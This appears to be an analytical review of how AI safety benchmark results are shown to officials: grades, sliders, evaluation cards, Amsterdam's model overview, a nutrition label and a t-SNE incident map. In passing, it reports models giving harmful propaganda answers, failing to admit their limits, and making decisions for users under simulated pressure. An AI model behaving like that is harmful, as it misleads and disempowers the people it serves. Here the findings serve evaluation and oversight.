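A faulty version distorts scores more in the worst-case view, where it can determine an item's score by itself. The published propaganda scenario, for example, tells the model to work without ethical constraints, even though the instructions for writing scenarios ruled out any language about ethics or compliance. Llama 4 Maverick's answer was still harmful, but the model was responding to that instruction as well as to a realistic setting.

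### Letter grades and colours

Letter grades are quick to read, but readers need to know the scale to interpret them. The dashboard has fifteen grades, and Emmerson and colleagues do not state the cut-offs. The printed grades fit fifteen equal bands of about 6.7 points, with B− starting at 60. In many American schools a B− starts at 80 per cent, so readers who assume the school scale would overrate Google's score of 60.9.

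Any cut-off separates some results that are nearly the same. Anthropic's score of 73.3 for cyber offence gets a B, as does OpenAI's 67.9, which is more than five points lower. But Anthropic's 73.4 on one of the benchmarks in that row gets a B+. The dashboard prints the score below each letter, so careful readers can notice this, but it gives no confidence intervals to show whether even a five-point difference is reliable.

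Emmerson and colleagues call the grades absolute because a model's grade does not depend on how other models perform. This is an advantage over a ranking, in which the best of several dangerous models still comes first. But the grade still depends on the benchmarks, the altered versions and the rule for combining them. With equal grade bands, the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B get a B in the average view and a D+ in the worst-case view.

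Letters from different scorecards are even less comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F, while the Systemic Risk Index gives them a B+ and a C+. The two use different scales, and the institute grades companies' practices while the Systemic Risk Index grades their models' answers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the companies for the institute on 37 indicators, mostly using public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. xAI was one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey. An official who reads "xAI: F" in a briefing needs to know which index the grade comes from.

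Colour makes a table of grades faster to scan, but each change of colour adds another cut-off. About one man in twelve has some form of colour blindness, usually difficulty telling red from green, the colours designers most often use for bad and good. This dashboard prints a letter and a number in every cell, so nobody has to rely on colour. A scale from light to dark in a single colour also helps, and stays readable when printed in black and white.

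### What each control lets a reader find out

The opening screen is an overview with nine companies across the top and five grades for each, one overall and one for each of four risks. It shows which companies do well or badly and on which risks, which is usually an official's first question. Details stay hidden until someone asks for them, so the screen remains readable.

Clicking on a risk opens the drill-down, which lists each benchmark behind the grade with its score, a sentence on what it tests, and a link to its source. A reader would find Google's D− there, as well as the single benchmark behind the loss of control grade. The drill-down leaves out the models' responses because Emmerson and colleagues keep harmful material out of the public interface. That is understandable, but an investigator would have to look elsewhere for exactly what a model said.

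The dashboard has switches that show the same evidence under different rules. One switches between the average and worst case, and another between companies and models. The model view is better for buyers, because an agency buys a particular model and a company's grade depends on which of its models the testers included.

A slider allows many settings instead of two. The one on this dashboard sets how much a model's capability counts, on the reasoning that a model which agrees to help with a cyberattack but cannot write working code poses less risk than one that can. The formula is:

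score(*w*) = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score from the benchmarks, *c* is the model's capability according to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score, and *w* is the position of the slider, from 0 to 1. At 0 only safety counts. At 1 only capability counts, and the least capable model gets the best score however it behaves. Between the ends, the formula is a weighted geometric mean. Take an invented capable model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 50, and a weaker one with *s* = 60 and *c* = 20:

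| Slider (*w*) | Capable model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 71 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 80 |

At 0.5 the scores are √(80 × 50), or 63, and √(60 × 80), or 69. The order reverses at about 0.38. A reader who moves the slider can see that the ranking depends on this setting, which a static table would not show.

The Code treats what a model can do and what it tends to do as separate sources of risk, so it is reasonable to consider both. Combining them into one score is more questionable, because low capability can then offset bad behaviour in the result. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. A trigger could identify which models need closer examination without improving any model's safety score.

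General capability may also be a poor guide to dangerous capability. One of the dashboard's diagnostics, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and a lower score means the model has more of it. In the worst-case view, all nine companies score below 10, and Anthropic and Mistral both score 8.1. Moving the slider to the right would reward a model for low general capability even if it had at least as much weapons knowledge as its rivals.

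### The survey of 21 people

Emmerson and colleagues recruited 21 people by convenience sampling, which means taking whoever is easy to reach. Participants explored the dashboard without instructions, then rated thirteen statements from 1 to 5. The table gives each statement's subject, average rating and standard deviation, and how many people chose 4 or 5.

| Subject of the statement | Average | Standard deviation | Ratings of 4 or 5 (of 21) |
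|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the score represents | 4.33 | 0.58 | 20 |
| Knowing whether a higher score is better or worse | 4.62 | 0.59 | 20 |
| Telling evidence about a model from evidence about an organisation | 4.19 | 1.25 | 16 |
| Reading grades without relying on colour alone | 3.90 | 0.94 | 13 |
| Telling whether the view is average or worst-case | 4.19 | 0.98 | 17 |
| Understanding how that choice can affect a ranking's meaning | 3.76 | 1.34 | 14 |
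| Understanding where the capability weights come from | 3.67 | 1.15 | 14 |
| Understanding how changing the weights affects the ranking | 3.86 | 0.96 | 16 |
| Feeling encouraged to try other reasonable settings | 4.05 | 0.92 | 15 |
| Finding the source, method and limitations behind a score | 3.76 | 1.00 | 15 |
| Understanding what the score does not represent | 3.24 | 1.09 | 10 |
| Telling missing measurements from poor results | 3.62 | 1.12 | 12 |
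| Seeing that one overall score cannot show an organisation is safe | 3.67 | 1.11 | 12 |

Twenty people said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. Without the second kind of understanding, an official might treat a B+ as a certificate of safety, which Emmerson and colleagues say it is not.

Participants reported their own understanding, as the paper acknowledges, so some of the twenty may have been wrong. Researchers could test comprehension by asking how many benchmarks support the loss-of-control grade, or whether a company with a B− for a risk can have a D− on one of the benchmarks behind it. All thirteen statements were also favourable to the dashboard, so participants who tend to agree with whatever they read would have raised every rating.

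The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people understood the dashboard better than they would have understood a plain table. Nobody had to make a decision with the dashboard either. The 21 respondents were not a random sample of officials, so the results provide little evidence about officials. Even with a random sample, ten out of 21 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28 to 68 per cent. The results do identify the limits of the score as the part of the dashboard that most needs work.

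A blunt warning at the top of the dashboard might help. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2026), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, tells users of its own dashboard not to rely on the indicators for any mechanical inference. Such a warning is easy to add, but it would probably help only partly, since warnings in the experiments on truncated axes reduced the error without removing it.

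### Do adjustable weights reveal assumptions or let readers pick a result?

The case for letting readers set the weights is that somebody always chooses them, and a fixed ranking hides the choice. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found good evidence of this in LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes by topic and found that about 30 per cent concerned programming and AI. The overall ranking therefore reflects developers' interests more than those of, say, a housing office.

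The overall ranking also hides large differences between categories. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. The model MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics.

Jung and colleagues then built an interface in which users choose the categories that matter to them, double the weight of some and watch the ranking change. Clicking on a model's result in a category opens the prompts behind it. Ten people with experience of AI development or evaluation used the interface to choose one of ten models for a particular purpose, such as a customer service chatbot, while explaining their thinking aloud.

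Several participants used the controls much as the designers had hoped. One who had considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories relevant to their work. Another saw that Kimi had won every comparison in one category of mathematics education, but disregarded the result because the sample was small. Others read the prompts and dropped subcategories that were irrelevant to their task.

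But the study also contains a mild example of what critics of adjustable weights fear. A participant choosing a model for mathematics teaching saw that MiniMax was bad at comparing decimal numbers, but gave this less weight because students could probably do it themselves. That may be sensible, or it may be an excuse to choose a model the participant already liked. Another participant planned to show colleagues the reweighted rankings to explain why a model was the best choice for them. A reweighted ranking looks like independent evidence even if someone adjusted the weights until their preferred model came first.

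Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims, incomplete understanding or their organisation's biases. Their study cannot show how often this happens, because it had only ten participants, none recruited as an overseer, and no independent standard for the right choice. Reweighting also cannot correct errors in the underlying data. When voters compared a correct and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, they chose the correct one only 74 per cent of the time.

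An interactive dashboard also lets readers test only the assumptions that have controls. The Systemic Risk Index has a slider for capability but not for the relative weight of the four risks, the choice of benchmarks or the boundaries between grades. Anyone can change these in the published code, but few officials will. A reader who has tried every setting on the screen may wrongly conclude that the result holds under every reasonable assumption.

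The objection is strongest when two companies' scores are close. In the worst-case view with the slider at 0, Anthropic has the highest score on all four risks, so no weighting could rank another company above it. xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai have overall scores of 59.6 and 59.3. xAI does better on weapons and cyber offence, and Z.ai does better on loss of control and manipulation, so the weights determine which ranks higher. A dashboard could mark which comparisons hold under every weighting and which depend on the reader's choice of weights.

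An agency can protect itself further by agreeing on its weights, and its reasons for them, before anyone sees the ranking. Staff who quote a grade should also give the date, the view and the slider setting, so that a colleague can reproduce the result and check whether it changes under other settings.

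## Evaluation results rewritten for officials in Evaluation Cards and in Amsterdam

A letter grade reduces test results to a symbol, but other displays keep the results and explain in plain language where they came from and what they mean. An early example is the model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's intended uses and test results. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues argued that such documents mostly suited experts in machine learning. They showed 30 people, including some analysts without that expertise, ordinary cards and interactive ones that let readers try out the model. The participants thought aloud and answered interview questions, so the study collected opinions about the cards and did not measure comprehension.

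Developers write their own model cards, which makes cards from different companies hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that gathers published results from many sources and notes how far readers can rely on them. Software fills in most of the fields from existing databases, because few developers adopted earlier forms that they had to complete by hand.

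### The path behind a score

Someone might claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. There are several versions and subsets of MATH, so the claim is ambiguous. Evaluation Cards gives each score a path with up to five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Entry for this score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Benchmarks with a related subject or method | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks, if the score belongs to one | Artificial Analysis |
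| Benchmark | A single test from the family or collection | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The way of scoring | Accuracy |

An official can see from the path that the 99.4 covers only part of one benchmark. They can also follow the path from a general claim about mathematics to the result that supports it. Warnings apply to that result rather than to everything called MATH.

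The warnings come from four checks, which Reuel and colleagues call signals:

- Reproducibility means that the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test. At a minimum these are the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents need three more fields, including the limits on the agent's run.
- Completeness is the share of 28 fields about a benchmark that contain information, such as its purpose, scoring and known limitations.
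- Provenance covers who reported the score, whether anyone else has reported it too, and which risks the benchmark relates to.
- Comparability concerns scores for the same model on the same test. The website flags them if they differ by more than 5 per cent of the scale, either between setups or between publishers.

The 5 per cent threshold is the same for every test, so it can flag differences that are due to chance and miss ones that matter. Suppose a model can solve half of a large pool of problems, and two publishers each test it on 100 problems drawn at random. Their scores would differ by more than five points over 40 per cent of the time by chance. Scores of 94.5 and 99 would not be flagged, although the first means more than five times as many errors.

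### One score in the two views

The website has a research view and a summary view, both based on the same records. The summary view is the default and is meant for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers.

Three organisations have published MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, ranging from 84.7 per cent (LLM Stats) to 98.9 per cent (Artificial Analysis). The table shows roughly how the two views would present the 98.9 per cent score. It assumes that the record lacks both basic settings, since 202 of the 213 results for GPT-5 lack at least one. The summary entries for settings and scale are the paper's examples, and the other entries apply its rules to this score.

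| Subject | Research view | Summary view |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Missing: temperature, maximum answer length | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
| Benchmark | Which of the 28 fields are filled | What it measures, its main caveat and its intended use |
| Source | Third party | An independent organisation reported this score |
| Agreement | Scores differ by 14.2 points, with a list of the settings that differ | Other organisations reported lower scores, so compare with care |
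| Scale | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | "Higher scores rank higher" |

The summary is much easier to read, but its sentence about settings is misleading. A prompt is the text a model receives, but the check concerns randomness and answer length. An official could reasonably conclude that nobody knows which questions the model answered, even though the questions may be public. The research view names the two missing settings, so a specialist would not make this mistake.

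### What the policy staff wanted

Reuel and colleagues interviewed technical and policy people between February and April 2026. The paper's abstract and its passages on limitations give the number of interviews as 10, but the main text and the methods appendix give it as 12. The appendix also lists 12 people, so 12 is probably right.

Five of the 12 interviewees count as policy interviewees, and all five said that policy staff need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical details. All five also wanted to know who had reported a score. Questions about whether there was enough documentation to make sense of a score came mainly from policy staff and others who interpret results for decisions.

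Feedback on the tool was generally positive. One policy interviewee called it better than the other ways of reviewing results, and another described the time it saves as "huge". These comments are evidence of what the interviewees preferred, and the interviewers had recruited them through their own networks. Three of the five policy interviewees, including the first one quoted, are specialists who also run or lead evaluations at government agencies, so at most two were overseers in the sense used here. Reuel and colleagues plan a more systematic study of usability.

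### The audit and its denominators

The website's records also show how well the field as a whole reports its results. In June 2026 they covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The main percentages have different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
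| Only one party has reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Organisations' scores differ by more than the threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations on the same metric |
| Parties' scores differ by more than the threshold on any metric | 7.2% | About 900 pairs with results from more than one party |

The last two rows describe the same kind of disagreement, found in 94 of 181 groups (51.9 per cent) and in about 65 of 900 pairs (7.2 per cent). Most of the 900 pairs presumably had no scores on the same metric to compare. The higher figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a very small part of the records and gives no reason to think that half of all published scores are wrong.

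Some disagreements may also result from the way the website combines its sources. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.2 has a score of 20.9 per cent from Hugging Face and 61.8 per cent from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the paper's example does not specify one, so the two scores may belong to different models. When checked, the software that matches names across sources was right for 98.3 per cent of models but only 77.4 per cent of benchmarks. Merging two different benchmarks can create false disagreements, and splitting one benchmark in two can make a score look as if nobody else has checked it.

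Documentation looks even worse than the settings, but this seems to be mainly because two thirds of the benchmarks have no benchmark card in the database. A benchmark card is a separate document that supplies most of the 28 fields in the completeness score, and the software had matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to one. The median benchmark scores 10.7 per cent, equivalent to three fields. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card score 93 per cent and the rest score 11 per cent. The makers of benchmarks without a card may still have described them thoroughly in a paper.

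The same caution applies to developers' own results. Both the developer and an outsider reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, while 16.6 per cent of the outsiders' records did contain them. This is poor reporting by developers, although a setting would also count as missing if a developer published it in a footnote and nobody copied it into the database.

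### How to show missing evidence

An empty field can mean that nobody ran the test, that the tester kept the result private, or that the database failed to pick up a published result. It can also mean that the field doesn't apply, for example because a developer doesn't let users change a model's temperature setting. None of these is a good or bad result, but an overseer needs to know which it is because she might commission a missing test, demand a private result, or search elsewhere for a published one.

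Leaving missing data blank is risky because readers may interpret the blank as a value. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes an online overview of AI models that the City of Amsterdam built for choosing systems for government work in Dutch. Its bars for energy use are shorter for more efficient models, so a model with no bar could look like the most efficient. The overview shows a question mark for closed commercial models such as GPT-4o, whose energy use the city could not measure.

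An average can hide the fact that a rating is missing. Amsterdam rates models from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality. Mistral Small 24B, a model from the French company Mistral, has ratings of 3, 3 and 4, and no rating for summarising. Counting the missing rating as zero would give the model an average of 2.5. Leaving it out gives 3.3, which probably still puts the model at a disadvantage, because 21 of the other 30 models got a 5 for summarising. The available evidence supports only a range, from 2.75 if the missing rating is a 1 to 3.75 if it is a 5. Displaying this range would keep officials from mistaking the missing rating for a judgement on the model.

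In a table, a gap should have its own symbol and a short reason, such as "not tested" or "supplier did not disclose". The symbol should not use the table's colour scale, since red would suggest failure and green success. When readers sort the table, models without a value should appear in a separate group, not at the top or bottom. These precautions are worth the space, since only 12 of the 21 people who tried the Systemic Risk Index said they could tell missing measurements from poor results.

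Treating gaps as neutral gives developers a reason to withhold bad results. Reuel and colleagues accept this to some extent, since their website shows omissions but attaches no grade or penalty to them. An official can be stricter and refuse to approve a system until the supplier provides the evidence. The display can support this decision rule without marking the missing test as failed.

Gaps are hardest to notice when the table has no cell for them. Amsterdam recognises sixteen protected grounds, including religion, sexual orientation and social class. Its overview has icons for bias by age, origin, disability and gender, with stronger colours for more bias. A reader who sees four pale icons could think that a model treats everyone equally, although the city found no suitable Dutch tests for most of the other grounds. A line such as "4 of 16 protected grounds tested" would correct that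 impression.

### Amsterdam's interviews and categories

Before building the overview, Amsterdam interviewed 18 of its data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. The interviewees, including those with technical skills, found existing leaderboards (ranked tables of models) hard to use and could not connect the scores to their own work. Even technical staff did not know MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and an official choosing a model to draft letters to residents learns little from a score of 88 per cent on it.

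Some also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model and ignore others that might do equally well in practice and fit the city's values better. These are self-reports, but people are probably more reliable when they say they do not understand a number than when they say they do.

A board of nine city experts helped choose what the overview should show. Inclusion and factual accuracy came top in a questionnaire that seven of them completed. In a separate survey, 429 users of the city's internal chatbot cared most about quality and factual accuracy, and much less about inclusion and sustainability. The overview mainly reflects the experts' priorities, and Samson and colleagues recommend that later versions give users' needs more weight.

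To rate factual accuracy, the city tested each model on Dutch translations of three benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. It averaged the three estimated scores and converted the average into one of five levels, shown as coloured pills. The published scores are consistent with boundaries between levels at about 50, 60 and 70 per cent. To rate honesty, the city wrote 530 prompts that a model could not or should not simply answer, for example because they contained a false premise or asked for very recent information. The score is the share of prompts for which the model acknowledged its limits.

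The levels can cause the mistake that the interviewees feared from raw scores. Here are two of Mistral's models:

| | Mistral Small 24B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy (%) | 70 | 71 |
| Level for factual accuracy | 3 | 4 |
| Honesty (%) | 41 | 21 |
| Level for honesty | 3 | 2 |
| Cost per 1,000 prompts | $0.15 | $0.46 |

Samson and colleagues write that a difference of one percentage point rarely matters for a government's decision, but here it gives the smaller model a 3 for factual accuracy and the other a 4. An official who shortlists only models with at least a 4 would reject the smaller model, even though it costs a third as much and its answers include a statement of its limits about twice as often.

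The same level also means different things in different columns. A 3 for factual accuracy corresponds to scores between about 60 and 70 per cent, but GPT-4o gets a 3 for honesty with 43 per cent, the highest honesty score of any model tested. It failed to admit what it did not know on more than half of the prompts, though most readers would probably take 3 out of 5 to mean that it usually does. On questions that needed specialist expertise, it admitted its limits 4 per cent of the time, and no model exceeded 12 per cent.

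The categories make large contrasts easy to find. GPT-5 gets a 4 for factual accuracy and a 1 for honesty, which should worry a city that plans to let it answer residents' questions. An official could miss that gap in a table of 31 models with decimals. But the city switched off the models' extra reasoning or set it as low as possible, while OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-5 came from a high setting, so the two sets of results come from very different conditions.

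The advisory board reviewed the overview before publication. Samson and colleagues do not report testing whether other officials understand it or choose better models with it. They recommend using it to shortlist models and then testing those models on the intended task.

### ImpactBench's nutrition label

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) propose summarising many measurements in an AI nutrition label, like those on food packaging, for parents, teachers, policymakers and others who are unlikely to read technical papers. The label shows how a model affects different areas of a person's life, such as learning, privacy and relationships. Readers can trace the results back to the measures and, unlike in the Systemic Risk Index, to the conversations behind them.

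The results come from 48,540 conversations in which one AI model played a teenager or an adult talking to one of ten tested models. Another model then judged whether the tested model had shown a particular behaviour. Some of the 809 behaviours were desirable, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, and some were harmful, such as making decisions for them. The tested models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1 per cent.

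The label reports each area separately because results vary widely by area. On privacy and security, models showed the desirable behaviours 80.6 per cent of the time and avoided the harmful ones 72.8 per cent of the time. On learning and skills, the figures were 45.9 and 16.3 per cent. A school official would learn more from the learning and skills results than from any overall score.

But the comparison with food labels could mislead her. A packet lists the amount of sugar in the food, whereas 16.3 per cent is the pass rate in conversations where a simulated user had instructions to push the model towards bad behaviour. Reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 61 of 86 sampled conversations. So the figure does not mean that the models harm pupils' learning in 84 per cent of ordinary conversations. This explanation needs to be on the label next to the number, because "avoided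 harm: 16%" looks like a measurement of everyday use.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also had experts check the automated judgements, and in 83.3 per cent of the reviewed cases most experts agreed with them. This supports the data behind the label but does not show that the label's intended readers interpret it correctly.

### Plain language and lost caveats

There is good reason to rewrite results when officials cannot use the original scores. The people interviewed in Amsterdam did not understand the raw numbers, and the policy staff who tried Evaluation Cards had no time to reconstruct the context of each score. A caveat in a technical appendix does not help officials who never open it. A short sentence such as "only the developer has reported this result" may affect their decisions more than a full account of the test settings would.

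Critics can reply that whoever writes the short version decides which caveats matter, usually without knowing what the reader has to decide. The researchers behind both projects share some of this concern. Samson and colleagues call it theoretically problematic to reduce honesty or bias to a single score, and warn that the overview may encourage simplistic conclusions. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present high completeness scores as proof of good tests, though the scores measure only documentation. They explain the difference in the paper and avoid grades, but admit they cannot fully prevent the misreading.

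Readers can switch between the two views in Evaluation Cards, so the summary removes nothing permanently, although many busy officials will probably never switch. The errors in the examples above came from imprecise wording in one case and from levels shown without their underlying numbers in the other, which suggests that plain language is not the main problem. Designers can fix both the wording and the missing numbers without making the text technical. For GPT-4o, Amsterdam could print "Honesty: 3 out of 5. Admitted its limits on 43% of test questions, but on only 4% of those that needed specialist expertise." An official can read that in a few seconds and see a reason not to use the model for legal or medical advice.

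## The AI Incident Database's map of similar incidents

Incident records are mostly text, so they can't be plotted directly the way benchmark scores can. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, has a map called the spatial view that positions incidents by the wording of their reports. Each incident is a numbered, coloured circle, and incidents with similar report texts fall closer together, according to the database's *Apps and Summaries* page. However, most distances on this kind of map mean very little, unlike distances on the geographic maps people are used to reading.

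### Purpose, position and colour

The map's builders stated its purpose as a "user story", a sentence in the voice of an imagined user, which Schwartz (2022) quotes in *User Story Spotlights*. The user wants to understand clusters of incidents in order to motivate work in research, policy, advocacy or engineering, so the intended readers included policy staff. People could already filter the database by a classification from CSET, but Schwartz explains that reports contain far more information than one classification can capture. Luna McNulty, an engineer on the project, built the map to group incidents by their text as well.

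Software positions incidents on the map by comparing texts, and the colours show how people classified them. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two CSET annotators independently classify each incident, covering the harm, the organisations and technologies involved, and the circumstances. Readers choose which part of the classification sets the colours. If they choose the kind of harm and find several colours in one tight group, the reports probably describe different harms in similar language. The similar language could reflect a shared cause, or only journalists' stock phrases.

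### From news reports to similarity scores

In this database, a report is usually a news article, and an incident consists of all the reports about one event. The software compares incidents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each incident's text. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022) describe in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* how they built this part of the software as students at Oregon State University.

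The software feeds the first 2,000 tokens of a report (roughly 2,000 words) to Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. Longformer produces a list of numbers for every token, and the software keeps only the list for an extra token at the beginning, which holds some information about the whole text. It then averages the lists of all the reports about an incident, so each incident has a single list, called its embedding, however many reports it has.

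The software compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity. For embeddings *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The examples here use lists of two numbers, though real embeddings have many more. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, because doubling a list doesn't change its direction, and similarity depends only on direction.

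Broce and colleagues tested the model by taking a report out of the database and having it pick the incident the report belonged to. The model was right about 94 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that it can match articles about the same event, which tend to share names, places and dates, but weaker evidence that it can match different events involving the same kind of failure. Reports of two car crashes with different causes could easily be more similar than reports of two chatbots that gave out wrong deadlines, one for evictions and one for tax returns. Even matching reports to events was still manual work for experts, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025).

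The number and length of an incident's news reports may also affect the results, though they have nothing to do with what the AI system did. Broce and colleagues noticed that incidents with few reports might be less likely to get high similarity scores, and that the model treats short texts differently from long articles.

Schwartz writes that the map uses the database's embedding model, presumably the one that Broce and colleagues described the month before, but they designed it to be easy to replace, so the current map may use another. Neither Schwartz nor the *Apps and Summaries* page names the projection, the method that turns embeddings into positions on a flat map. A likely candidate is t-SNE, which Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2025) used in *Atlas of AI Risks* for a similar map that they tested against an imitation of the database's view. An official who wants to cite a cluster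 from the spatial view should first ask the database's staff which embedding model, projection and settings produced it.

### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, where "embedding" means the flat map, not the list of numbers for a text. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced the method in 2008. It is designed to keep neighbours together rather than to preserve every distance. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) sets out its formulas.

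The first step turns distances between embeddings into probabilities. From the point of view of incident *i*, the probability that incident *j* is its neighbour is:

*p*(*j* | *i*) = e^(−*d*(*i*, *j*)² ÷ 2*σ*²) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all incidents other than *i*

Here *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the two embeddings, and *σ* sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Each incident has its own *σ*. This invented example shows how one incident would divide its probability among three others, K, L and M:

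| Other incident | Distance | Probability if *σ* = 1 (%) | Probability if *σ* = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 81 | 49 |
| L | 2 | 18 | 33 |
| M | 3 | 1 | 18 |

A small *σ* gives nearly all the probability to the closest incident, and a larger one spreads it out. The analyst controls this through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Its definition uses the entropy *H*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

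perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −the sum of *p*(*j* | *i*) × log₂ *p*(*j* | *i*)

An incident whose probability is split equally among five others has a perplexity of exactly 5. In the table, the perplexity is about 1.7 when *σ* is 1 and 2.8 when *σ* is 2. The analyst chooses one perplexity for the whole map, and the computer then finds the *σ* for each incident that produces it. Perplexity as a measure of language models uses the same mathematics for a different purpose.

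For each pair, t-SNE then adds the two probabilities, one from each incident's point of view, and divides by twice the number of incidents. The result, *p*(*i*, *j*), adds up to 1 over the whole map. The flat map has its own neighbour probabilities, where *r*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between two dots:

*q*(*i*, *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *r*(*i*, *j*)²) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all pairs

The computer starts with some arrangement of the dots and moves them in small steps to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the first. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical:

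divergence = the sum over all pairs of *p*(*i*, *j*) × ln(*p*(*i*, *j*) ÷ *q*(*i*, *j*))

This measure gives some errors much more weight than others. If a pair has a probability of 0.10 in the original data but only 0.01 on the map, it adds 0.10 × ln 10, or 0.23, to the divergence. If the figures are the other way round, the pair subtracts 0.02. Placing unrelated incidents close together increases the divergence only indirectly, because the map's probabilities must add up to 1 and less is then left for the true neighbours. t-SNE therefore puts more weight on keeping neighbours together than on keeping unrelated incidents apart.

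The different shapes of the two formulas also create wide gaps. With *σ* = 1 and the divisions by the sums left out, the first formula gives 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.011 at a distance of 3. The second formula gives the same values when the dots are 0.8 and 9.4 apart. A threefold difference in distance in the data therefore becomes about a twelvefold difference on the map. This is deliberate, since a flat map has much less room than the original space and the dots would otherwise crowd together.

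The computer stops when no small move improves the arrangement, although a completely different arrangement might be better. The same incidents can therefore produce different maps if they start in different positions.

UMAP, a method from 2018, also concentrates on neighbours. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, explain that it first links each item to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, giving each link a strength, and then looks for a flat layout with similar links. It measures the mismatch using cross-entropy, which in principle penalises false links on the map directly, as well as missing ones. UMAP maps look a little different from t-SNE maps, but Jeon and colleagues treat both methods as reliable for one set of tasks and unreliable for another.

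### Why a flat map has to distort

No method could remove the distortion entirely. Suppose four incidents are equally different from one another: a car crash, a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error, a fake video of a politician and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Three of them can go at the corners of a triangle with equal sides. The only point on the map equally far from all three is the triangle's centre, but that is just 0.58 of a side from each corner. The fourth incident would have to go above the triangle, forming a pyramid, and the map has only two dimensions.

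A square is the closest a flat map can come to placing four equally dissimilar incidents at equal distances from one another. Its diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides (the square root of 2). No flat arrangement has a smaller ratio between its longest and shortest distances, because any four points include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least 1.41 times as long as the shorter of the other two. Some pairs therefore look less alike than others on the map, although all six are equally unlike. If the crash and the fake video are on a diagonal, a reader could wrongly conclude that they have less in common than the crash and the arrest.

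More incidents make this worse, since placing *n* points at equal distances from one another takes *n* − 1 dimensions. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof by Snoeck and colleagues (2026) that any method that draws data in a fixed, small number of dimensions will misrepresent the neighbours in almost all data sets. A particular t-SNE map can therefore show the wrong neighbours, even though t-SNE is designed mainly to preserve them.

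### Safe and unsafe readings

| What the reader sees | Tempting conclusion | What the map supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots close together | The reports are similar | Often true, but both records need reading |
| A tight group of dots | These incidents are of one kind | A lead to check |
| One group covers more area than another | It is more varied | Nothing |
| Two groups far apart | They have little in common | Nothing |
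| Empty space | Such incidents do not happen | Nothing |
| A dot at the far right or top | It has more of some quality | Nothing |

The area of a group is not a reliable measure of how varied its incidents are, because t-SNE gives every incident about the same effective number of neighbours. It uses a smaller *σ* where incidents are densely packed than where they are sparse, which evens out differences in density on the map. Fifty almost identical reports of robotaxi faults could take up as much room as fifty very different complaints about chatbots. The number of dots in a group is still a valid count of the incidents in it, though MIT, whose incident tracker uses the database's reports, warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

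That bias can also leave gaps in the map where nobody reported the incidents that occurred. A gap could instead appear because t-SNE pushed two groups apart.

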